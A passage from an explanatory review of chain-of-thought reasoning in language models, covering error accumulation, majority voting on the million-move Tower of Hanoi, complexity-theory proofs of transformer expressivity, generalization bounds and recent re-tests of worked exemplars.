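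This fall is separate from propagation, because Sinha and colleagues marked a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. They suspected two causes, the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the model's previous answers with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

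The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy dropped further as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but also got worse after a faulty one. The team call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may be more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contains many.

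Once a chain contains a mistake, self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely, so errors are not independent. But this can't explain why models fall below pⁿ, the predicted chance of completing all n steps without an error, because a chain without errors has no earlier mistakes to imitate. The first mistake must have another cause, such as the length of the text or a harder step.

### A million moves, one at a time

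If long texts and earlier mistakes make steps unreliable, a model should do better when its input contains neither. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which the reasoning models in the Apple study collapsed at seven or eight disks. The test used 20 disks, which take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which a program put into the next prompt. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

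They first measured how often various models got a single move wrong, and found that the rate hardly changed as the number of disks rose. The simple formula's assumption of a constant p is therefore realistic here. But a constant error rate is not enough to complete a task of this size, because at one error per 1,000 moves, a million moves would contain about 1,000 errors.

To remove them, the team sampled several answers for every move and stopped when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

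1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. In theory, a lead of four votes would be enough for a task a thousand times as long. With k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

On long tasks, a majority vote has to be taken after every move. Sinha and colleagues found that voting over complete answers helped only marginally with their running totals. If an answer covers 100 moves and each is right 99% of the time, only 37% of answers are right throughout, and the rest go wrong in many different places. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per model call, but only slightly faster than the length of the task when each call covers one move.

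Voting also requires that repeated attempts don't make the same mistake, which happened slightly more often than the theory assumed. A few positions were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced such repeated errors by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. On a task this easy, a long reply was mostly a sign that the model had become confused, and replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

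The experiment shows less about reasoning than its title might suggest, because the team supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. But it shows that a small model can carry out a known procedure for a million steps if it gets a short, correct description of the current state at each step. A lack of skill at individual moves is therefore a poor explanation for the collapse at eight disks. It is unclear which change mattered most, because the team shortened the text, removed earlier mistakes and added voting all at once.

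### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A falling accuracy curve looks much the same whatever causes it. At least four causes are possible, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
| --- | --- |
| Accumulating slips | Steps are equally reliable in short and long problems, and overall accuracy follows pⁿ |
| Step accuracy that falls with length | The same kind of step fails more often in a longer problem, even when everything before it is correct |
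| A missing or wrong decomposition | The failures disappear when the model receives the right subproblems |
| Copying the exemplars | The chain keeps the exemplars' length or layout where the problem needs another, and changes when they do |

The clearest example of accumulating slips is the 20-disk puzzle, where voting had little to correct besides slips in single moves. Falling step accuracy is clearest in the running totals, where smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no mistakes. The Apple team's Tower of Hanoi results also suggest that step accuracy falls, because a constant error rate high enough to explain the failures at eight disks would be too high to explain the successes at five.

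For GSM8K, the evidence favors faulty decomposition as the cause. When people wrote the subproblems for it, Codex could solve nearly all the problems it had previously failed. This fits the large share of missing steps and misunderstandings in the chains that Wei and colleagues read. On SCAN, splitting each command first likewise removed almost all of Codex's failures. However, a correct decomposition often makes the individual steps shorter too, so these gains don't entirely exclude the second cause. Faulty decomposition also can't be the whole explanation for every task, because the models in the running-total experiment had a complete plan and still failed.

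Copying is the hardest cause to identify. In the printed failures, Codex went through every word in lists of up to 12, so it did not copy the length of its last-letter exemplars, which had two or three words. It did copy their layout, joining all the letters at the end, and this made a trivial step hard. Adding exemplars with the same layout hardly helped. Two exemplars with the least-to-most layout helped a lot, although that method also split the work into separate calls. In this task, the second and fourth causes probably describe the same failure, since the step that became unreliable was the one whose form came from the exemplars.

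A model may also copy from its training data. Dziri and colleagues checked how often parts of each test problem's graph had appeared in the fine-tuning data. These parts had appeared significantly more often for problems the model solved than for those it failed. They interpreted this as pattern matching rather than general reasoning. But a model that does calculate would show the same result, because it would be more reliable at the calculations it had seen most often.

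### Errors that the model repairs

The arguments that errors accumulate all assume that a mistake is permanent. Sinha and colleagues trace this assumption to a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued that models of this type are doomed because their errors compound. But people often notice and fix their mistakes in long calculations. A model can do the same by writing "wait, 7 × 9 is 63", since the next step doesn't have to build on the wrong value.

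Even a modest rate of recovery can keep accuracy on very long chains from falling to zero. In the formal analysis by Dziri and colleagues, if a correct chain goes wrong with probability ε at each step and a wrong one recovers with probability at most c, accuracy can level off as high as c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 1% per step, a recovery rate of 0.01% gives a ceiling of about 1%, while a rate of 20% gives 95%. The analysis assumes that c is much smaller than ε, because it counts a model as recovering only when a second error cancels the first. That assumption is reasonable for a model that never revisits earlier steps, but much less so for one that checks its work.

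Sinha and colleagues found that telling ordinary models to verify their own answers did not fully remove self-conditioning. Deleting the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer over a plausible continuation. Or they may start afresh at each turn, because the software deletes their earlier reasoning and they don't refer back to their old answers.

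Reasoning models also managed far more steps in one go. In a last test, the team listed many words at once, asked only for the final total and looked for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With their reasoning switched on, these models of 2025 reached the following lengths:

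| Model | Words added in one turn |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5 never corrected an error, it must have made only about one in 10,000 steps. It may equally have made more and corrected most of them, and the final totals don't show which happened. The task also helps in a way that other long tasks don't, by letting a model add the numbers in groups instead of keeping a single running total.

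Checking uses tokens, and a model that depends on it can do badly when it runs out of them. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited models to a fraction of the tokens they normally used on mathematics problems. At half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with a chain of thought, compared with 53% when it answered without any reasoning. The team suggest that an unfinished chain misleads the model, though some chains may just have ended before they reached an answer. Grok 4.1 did much better, solving 80% to 90% of the problems with 30% of its usual tokens.

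## Proofs and controlled training experiments

Mathematicians can prove what a transformer of a given size can compute, with and without written steps. Their proofs explain why a chain of thought can help, and training experiments on artificial data show when a network learns to use one.

### Following a ball through a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then those in 1 and 5, then those in 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 5, then to 1, then to 3. Each swap is easy to follow, but its effect depends on where the earlier ones left the ball.

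A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt at the same time, in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position can collect information from earlier positions and do a small calculation with it. If one layer handled one swap, a network with 30 layers could follow the ball through 30 swaps. A faster method works out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all in parallel, then combines those results in pairs. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take only 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the network has layers.

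Now suppose the model writes down the ball's position after every swap. Each new token starts another pass through all the layers, with the latest position already in the text, so each pass only has to handle one swap. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as increasing the network's "effective depth", which grows with the length of the chain.

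### What a direct answer can compute

The proofs compare transformers with circuits, networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. Complexity theorists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

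| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does a string contain a 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, with depth that grows as the logarithm of the input's length | Where is the ball after a list of swaps? |
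| L | A program whose working memory grows as the logarithm of the input's length | Where does a trail of arrows lead, with one arrow leaving each box? |
| P | A program whose running time is polynomial | Does a system of linear equations have a solution? |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. Most experts believe TC⁰ is also smaller than NC¹, but this is unproven, and the proofs depend on it. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, but only with five or more cups.

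According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer directly in the class TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the ball through lists of every length. But twenty rounds of halving reduce a million swaps to one, so the proofs don't rule out a network with dozens of layers handling any list people are likely to give it.

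### How many written steps are needed

In a 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the cup problem |
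| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps is about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which so few would help.

The positive results come from showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. For each action the machine takes, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, then looks up the symbol the machine last wrote there. A task that takes the machine t actions therefore takes the transformer t tokens.

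This construction assumes that the numbers inside the network have enough digits to represent any position in the text, so their precision grows as the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes that attention, the mechanism that collects information from other tokens, gives equal weight to every token it selects and none to the rest. It lets a token use earlier tokens but not itself, and lets the network rescale a chosen part of a layer's input instead of all of it. Real transformers differ somewhat on each point. The upper limits in the table hold even without the assumptions about attention and rescaling.

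In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that a transformer stores every number at a fixed precision, as real hardware does. With no written steps, or only about log n of them for an input of length n, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, so on long enough strings it can't even tell whether the number of 1s is odd. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. With T written steps, the transformer can carry out any circuit of T gates, provided the length of the list of numbers representing each token grows as log n.

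In this construction, each token gives the output of one gate. To compute "x₂ and not x₁", the transformer first writes the value of "not x₁", then reads it back and combines it with x₂. Li and colleagues argue that dots didn't help in Wei's experiment because a row of dots records no such value.

Feng's team proved similar results for arithmetic and linear equations, using whole numbers that start again from 0 when they reach a prime. If that prime is 7, a chain for (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 goes to 5 × 4 − 1, then 6 − 1, then 5. Each step does one operation and copies the rest. If the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answer directly for expressions of every length. With written steps, five layers are enough for expressions of any length, and four are enough for systems of linear equations.

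The team extended the result to dynamic programming, in which a program solves subproblems in order and saves each answer for later. Least-to-most prompting has a model work in much the same way.

### Suitable weights exist, but training has to find them

All of these proofs construct a network by choosing its parameters, also called weights. In the circuit construction, the weights describe every gate, so the whole procedure is in the network before it receives a question, and the network does not learn it from exemplars.

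The circuit proof also allows different weights for every input length. Feng's network keeps the same size for all lengths, but its weights may depend on the longest expression it must handle. So neither result shows whether a model that solves short problems will solve long ones. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths, but they too choose its weights by hand.

This theory also leaves out prompts, and Feng and colleagues list how prompts trigger written steps as an open question. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) object that the depth explanation ignores a model's uncertainty about which task the user wants. They treat every training document as the product of a hidden task, and a prompt as evidence about the intended task. In their analysis, ordinary exemplars make that task more probable, while exemplars with a chain of thought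 lead the model through a sequence of simpler tasks, which they assume it mastered in training. This is compatible with the depth explanation, since a model must be able to carry out a procedure, and something must also lead it to select that procedure.

Training experiments by Li and colleagues show that the extra computation matters in practice. A chain of thought in the training data gives a network both more passes and more information about how to solve the problem. To separate these two advantages, the team trained some small transformers with "hints". These networks had to predict the correct intermediate results at earlier positions but did not receive their own predictions as input, so they got the information without the extra sequential computation.

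One task was to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among the five objects, but networks that wrote out the partial results could solve the task. On this and two other tasks that seem to require sequential work, chains always did better than hints, especially in networks with few layers. The team trained separately for each length, so the experiment doesn't test whether networks generalize to lengths they weren't trained on.

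### A bound on the final error

How much can errors in single steps harm the final answer? Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyzed a model that has learned individual steps but has never seen the complete task. For example, it may have learned to translate English into French and French into German, and now has to get from English to German by way of French. Their main result is

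R ≤ C(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T), where C = Bk / log 2.

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the number of steps, the last of which gives the final answer.
- Rᵢ is the risk at step i, meaning the model's average penalty there when all the earlier steps are correct. The penalty for a token is −log of the probability the model gave to the correct one.
- R is the risk of the final answer when the model has to rely on its own steps.
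- k is the number of tokens in a step.
- B is the largest penalty a token can receive, since the analysis caps it.

If the model picks a wrong token, it gave the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the penalty is at least log 2. A step with a mistake therefore has an average penalty of at least (log 2)/k. If a step's risk is low, mistakes there are rare, and a wrong earlier step can affect the final answer only when such a mistake occurs. C does not depend on T.

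When every step has the same risk of a mistake, the bound for T = 16 steps is four times the bound for T = 4. Liang's team showed that, in general, no argument based only on step risks can avoid this growth. They constructed a task in which every mistake is permanent, as the simple accumulation formula assumes. With a 1% chance of a mistake per step, the final answer is wrong 3.9% of the time after 4 steps and 14.9% of the time after 16, close to the 4% and 16% given by adding the step risks.

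The constant C can be large, though. It is about 66 with 10 tokens per step and a cap of 4.6, which is the penalty for giving the correct token a probability of 1%. Even if the risk at every step is only 0.001, the bound on the final risk is then 0.27 for 4 steps and 1.06 for 16. The bound is much more useful for seeing how errors grow than for predicting a model's accuracy.

A model also learns from a limited number of examples, so it may not be the best one of its type. For the model that fits its training examples best, the bound becomes

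R ≤ C(R₁* + R₂* + … + R_T* + E), where E grows as √(T/n).

Here R₁* to R_T* are the step risks of the best model of the same type, and n is the number of training examples for each step. The estimation term E reflects the effect of limited data and also depends on model size. With 10,000 examples per step, √(T/n) is 0.02 for T = 4 and 0.04 for T = 16, so E doubles when the number of steps quadruples. Analyzing each step separately would have given a fourfold increase. The increase is smaller because one model is used for all the steps, so the analysis can pool all nT examples.

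If the total number of examples is fixed, 16 steps leave a quarter as many examples for each step as 4 steps would, and E quadruples. The team showed that the square-root rate can't be improved for training that simply minimizes the error on the examples, by constructing a task in which the extra risk grows at least as fast as √(T/n) when T is no larger than n.

### When the steps themselves change

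The bound so far assumes that each step of the new task resembles the steps in the training data. If some steps differ, Liang and colleagues add 2(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T) inside the brackets. Dᵢ is the largest difference that any model of the given type can have between its risk on the new version of step i and its risk on the training version. If every step has shifted equally, this term is four times as large for 16 steps as for 4.

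Dᵢ is a worst case, and a flexible network could in principle be right on every short input and wrong on every long one. Dᵢ could then be almost as large as the maximum penalty, so the bound would guarantee very little. Experiments are needed to determine how well a trained model performs under such a change.

For this, the team created Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. There are five operations: reverse the string, substitute letters in fixed pairs, duplicate every letter, remove consecutive duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. For "αγ" and the list "duplicate, reverse, substitute", the results are ααγγ, γγαα and δδββ. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 5,000 steps in total, and tested it on lists of up to nine operations (accuracy in percent):

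| Training problems | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 operation | yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 operations | yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 or 5 operations | yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 1 operation | no | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 operations | no | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 or 5 operations | no | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

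Written steps helped greatly, and the model did well on lists three times as long as those in its training data. After training on three operations, it failed on 0.7% of three-operation problems and 20.7% of nine-operation problems. If each step had stayed as accurate, it would have failed on only about 2% of the nine-operation problems, so longer lists evidently made the individual steps harder. One likely reason is that each duplication doubles the string, so longer lists tend to produce longer strings.

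The model could also combine operations in new ways. In another test, one operation appeared only on its own in the training data, while the others also appeared in lists of three and five. On nine-operation problems, accuracy was 87.1% when the isolated operation was reversal and 66.7% when it was duplication. Without written steps, accuracy was 5.5% and 3.4%, respectively.

In the normal format, every step repeats the current string and the remaining operations. When the team removed the remaining operations from the steps, average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on problems with three operations and from 85.4% to 67.6% on problems with seven. The model could still have worked out the next operation from the full list in the question, but this gets harder as the list grows. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

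Experiments on GSM8K gave weaker support. The team fine-tuned two models on 30,000 mathematics problems from another collection, MetaMathQA:

| Training | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 64.4 |
| Solutions with steps | 39.1 | 79.2 |
| Answers only | 8.2 | 19.4 |

Qwen2.5-3B lost more than two thirds of its accuracy when trained on answers alone, presumably because it learned to skip the steps it had been writing. The team then chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer. Accuracy stayed between 36.6% and 38.7% for Llama2-7B and between 78.6% and 79.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. But these changes were mild, and the team describes them as shifts within one family of problems, so the results are weak evidence about problems much harder than those in training.

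### Small mistakes that grow

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) gives a different analysis, treating a chain of thought as a series of questions that a model generates and answers. For 7 × 26, the questions and answers are 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

Their bound on the final risk has two parts. The first is the risk on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct. A chain of thought helps because this risk can be low even if the model has never seen a product like 7 × 26. The last question is only the addition 140 + 42. The second part is the risk added when an earlier mistake leads to the wrong last question. If the model calculates 7 × 6 = 48, it then adds 140 + 48 correctly and answers 188.

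This cost depends on how sensitive the process is to small changes. Let φ be the largest factor by which the model can magnify a difference between two questions when it answers them, and let δ be the corresponding factor for the rule that forms the next question. If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the bound on the cost of K steps contains the amplification factor

α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻².

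| φδ | α for 4 steps | α for 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 32,767 |

Errors stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. If nothing limits how much the model, the rule or the measure of error can magnify a difference, the resulting error can be as large as the measure allows, even for a model whose answers are all extremely close to correct.

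Exponential growth doesn't contradict the additive bound of Liang and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues measure how far an answer is from the correct one. By that measure, an error of 1 that doubles at each of ten steps becomes 1,024. Most experiments on chain-of-thought prompting mark answers as right or wrong, so both errors count the same and the additive bound is more relevant. The factors φ and δ are also hard to estimate for ordinary language, where changing one word can reverse an answer.

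Both analyses leave out the choice of steps. Liang's team assumes that the training data contain the correct steps, and Zhang's team assumes that the rule for forming questions is available in advance. Finding the right subproblem is often the hard part of a word problem, so neither bound covers the most common failures on these problems.

### Facts that never appear together

A direct answer can fail for reasons other than lack of depth. Answering a question about the climate of France's capital requires two facts, that the capital is Paris and that Paris has an oceanic climate. An encyclopedia may give these facts on separate pages and never connect them. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proposed that written steps help when training data have this local structure.

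Take three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, where A influences B and B influences C. If the training data show A with B and B with C, but never A with C, a model can still connect them by going through B:

P(C | A) = P(C | B) P(B | A) + P(C | not B) P(not B | A).

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% when it isn't. Then C is true 73% of the time when A is. The team proved, under a simplified model of training, that for chains of this kind, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering directly.

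They then trained a 10-layer model, a smaller version of GPT-2, from scratch on artificial data. Each dataset had 100 variables with random links between them and a million samples of their values. In the local datasets, each sample contained only variables that were close together in the network of links. They also chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never included both variables of a pair in the same sample. In the test, the model received the value of one variable from such a pair and had to estimate the probability of the other's value, either immediately or after writing the values of other variables.

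Written steps greatly improved these estimates when the data were local. The model chose useful intermediate variables without any worked examples, and its estimates were practically as good as when the team chose the variables for it. Writing steps about irrelevant variables didn't help. Steps also brought no substantial improvement when training samples contained nearly all the variables, or when they grouped variables that had little influence on one another. In the second case, the model had not learned reliable single steps to combine. Its direct estimates were typically off by about 23 percentage points even for variables that could appear together in training, compared with 6 points for the local data.

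To match the accuracy of a model trained on local data with written steps, a model that answered directly also needed more than three times as much training, even though its data included the pairs in question. A network of this size could therefore answer directly, and the written steps made up for missing observations more than for missing layers. Prystawski and colleagues consider their results most relevant to zero-shot prompting, where the model must find its own steps. They warn that real reasoning involves much richer statements than the values of 100 variables.

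### Training on short problems

The samples in these datasets could all be short. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the problem gets longer. They fine-tuned four LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. The training strings had up to about 20 digits and the test strings up to 40. In another task, the models had to find the final value in programs that assign "true" or "false" to variables. The training programs had 3 to 8 lines and the test programs up to 19.

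All four models were nearly perfect at the training lengths but got much worse beyond them, and the largest did little better than the smallest. To test whether text length caused the drop, the team kept every string at 30 digits and changed only the number of 1s. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was always right within that range and no better than guessing outside it. It seems to have learned to count the 1s and recognize which totals are odd, rather than to update a running result.

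Adding written steps to the training data didn't solve the problem. For the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the steps were 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, which show after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). On longer strings, the models made mistakes even in early steps that they got right on short strings. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble finding the relevant digit among so many others. Adding filler to give all inputs the same length helped only partly.

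Few-shot prompting did better. Given a few short examples of the same problem in the form of coin flips, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters and no fine-tuning kept a substantial part of its accuracy on up to 20 flips. The format may have helped, because each flip had a number and a name, such as "(4) Then Williams flips", and the matching step repeated both. The numbered chain therefore recorded the result so far and which flip came next, while the chain of 0s and 1s recorded only the result.

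The advantage of prompting depended on what the model could already do. On the coin task, training with examples in the prompt improved accuracy further and kept the error rate per step roughly constant. On the program task, where the original model was weak, the same training made little difference.

Feng and colleagues had more success with training. Their three-layer networks learned from chains that copied the whole remaining expression onto every new line, so each step depended only on the line before it. After training on expressions with 1 to 15 operations, a network still did well on those with 16 to 18. This is a much smaller extension than from 20 digits to 40, so it doesn't show that training on complete chains solves the problem in general.

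Models trained on the same data can also learn different solutions. Anil's team trained the same model on the same data with different settings, such as the learning rate. The models did equally well on strings of the lengths used in training, but some did much better than others on longer ones. Testing a model only on problems like those it was trained on may therefore not reveal whether it learned the general procedure or a shortcut.

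### What small models can tell us about large ones

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports the most negative result. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on letter-string puzzles, such as applying two rules to turn APPL into CCYN. The models gave correct chains for familiar combinations of rules. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers changed the combination, the string length or the prompt format, although a little extra training on the new kind of problem restored much of it. The researchers concluded that chains of thought reproduce patterns from the training data and become unreliable outside them.

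One objection to these experiments is that the models had seen almost nothing in training. A network trained only on four-letter strings gets no evidence that length can vary, while a commercial language model is trained on text of many lengths and formats. The Atom-Task results support this objection. Qwen3-4B, which was trained on a great deal of text before its fine-tuning, could use an operation in nine-step problems after seeing it only in isolation. Failure in a tiny network therefore doesn't show that a large model will fail in the same way. The small networks do show that a model can produce fluent, correct chains on familiar problems without having learned a general procedure.

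Increasing model size alone isn't enough, since the LaMDA model with 64 billion parameters failed on longer strings much as the smallest one did. In both the proofs and the experiments, written steps generalize best when each step is familiar and the text records everything the next step needs. The imitation Turing machine works because its chain contains every past state, symbol and move. Qwen3-4B did best on long lists when it repeated the remaining operations. A complete record doesn't help if the model can't carry out the next step, as the samples of unrelated variables showed.

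These conditions also explain why algorithmic prompting worked on long additions, since that format copied the remaining digits and the carry into every step. Anyone can read a chain of thought to check whether it records enough information, but it is harder to check whether the steps are familiar to the model, because developers usually keep their training data private.

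## Examples and instructions tested again on recent models

By 2023, ChatGPT was writing out steps for arithmetic without being asked. Researchers have since repeated the 2022 comparisons on newer models to find out how much worked examples and "step by step" instructions still help.

### Mostly mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for results comparing chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking coins or sorting words, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

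The team then tested 14 models on 20 datasets, comparing an instruction to think step by step with an instruction to answer immediately. The step-by-step instruction raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, the two instructions gave almost the same accuracy. The exception was StrategyQA, which was designed to reward splitting a question into parts and showed consistent gains in 10 models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had also found large gains in arithmetic and mixed results on common sense.

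The contrast appears within a single benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Sprague's team sorted its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from steps. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and its presence depends partly on what the model writes. The result shows that steps help when the model calculates, but a user can't use it to predict which questions will lead the model to calculate.

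The team separated planning from calculation to find out which part improves. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. A plan for this problem is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2. The models wrote such programs and then either stated the result immediately, worked through the program in steps, or had a Python interpreter run it.

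On many datasets, having the model write a plan and then state the result brought only a small part of the gain. Having it work through the plan in steps brought much more, and running the plan in the interpreter worked best in most settings. Chains of thought therefore help largely by letting a model carry out a calculation and keep track of it, which ordinary software does more reliably.

This is compatible with the error analyses of GSM8K, in which missing steps and misunderstandings far outnumbered calculation errors. Those analyses covered problems that models still got wrong with a chain of thought, while Sprague and colleagues looked at where the gain came from. If a technique fixes most calculation failures, the failures that remain will mainly be of other kinds.

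### A scoring fault that favored exemplars

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether worked examples still help when the prompt already includes an instruction. They tested open models from several families, including Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3, on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and box its final answer with a standard typesetting command.

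They found that two widely used evaluation packages, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, scored GSM8K by taking the last number in the output. If a model put the correct answer, 18, in the box and then added that this is enough for 3 children, the software would take 3 as the answer and mark it wrong. Exemplars end with "So the answer is" and a number, so a model that copies their format also ends with its answer.

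With this scoring, eight exemplars consistently beat the instruction alone. Cheng's team also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx", and accuracy fell as they hid more. The exemplars still helped a little when only the phrase "So the answer is" remained, but without it accuracy fell to the level of the instruction alone. Because these scores came from the faulty method, they mostly show how well exemplars get a model to put its answer where the software searches for it.

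The advantage disappeared when the team read the answer from the box. They tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars, including Fu's method of picking the solutions with the most steps. Accuracy was generally no higher than with the instruction alone. When they varied the number of exemplars, a few prompts scored about 0.2 points higher on GSM8K, but nearly all scored lower on MATH.

Exemplars written by the stronger models Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 generally worked better than ordinary ones, but they worked better than using no exemplars in only a few cases. The models given these exemplars did not start checking their own reasoning the way DeepSeek-R1 does.

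Some weaker models still gained significantly from exemplars under the corrected scoring, including LLaMA2-7B, the original Qwen-7B and the very small LLaMA3.2-1B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer and much smaller than LLaMA2-7B, did best without exemplars.

The scoring fault can't explain the original 2022 results, because Wei's standard exemplars also ended with "The answer is", and Kojima's team asked for the final answer in a second call.

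### Do strong models ignore exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars, partly because damaging the exemplars barely changed accuracy in most settings. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced than with the original prompt.

The other evidence comes from the model's attention weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer tokens attended little to the exemplars and much more to the instruction and the question. This evidence is weaker, because many small weights can add up and attention weights don't measure how much a token affects the output.

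The team's own error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight of them, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding exemplars changed the result on about one problem in seven, correcting about as many answers as it made wrong. Some of these results may have changed simply because the prompt did, whatever the exemplars contained. The counts still support the claim that exemplars bring these models no overall gain on this kind of mathematics.

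### When exemplars lower the score

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction as well in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K: Mathstral, which its developer tuned for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They chose exemplars at random and averaged the results over ten runs. They used a follow-up prompt to extract the answer from the exemplar-based replies. The table shows accuracy in percent.

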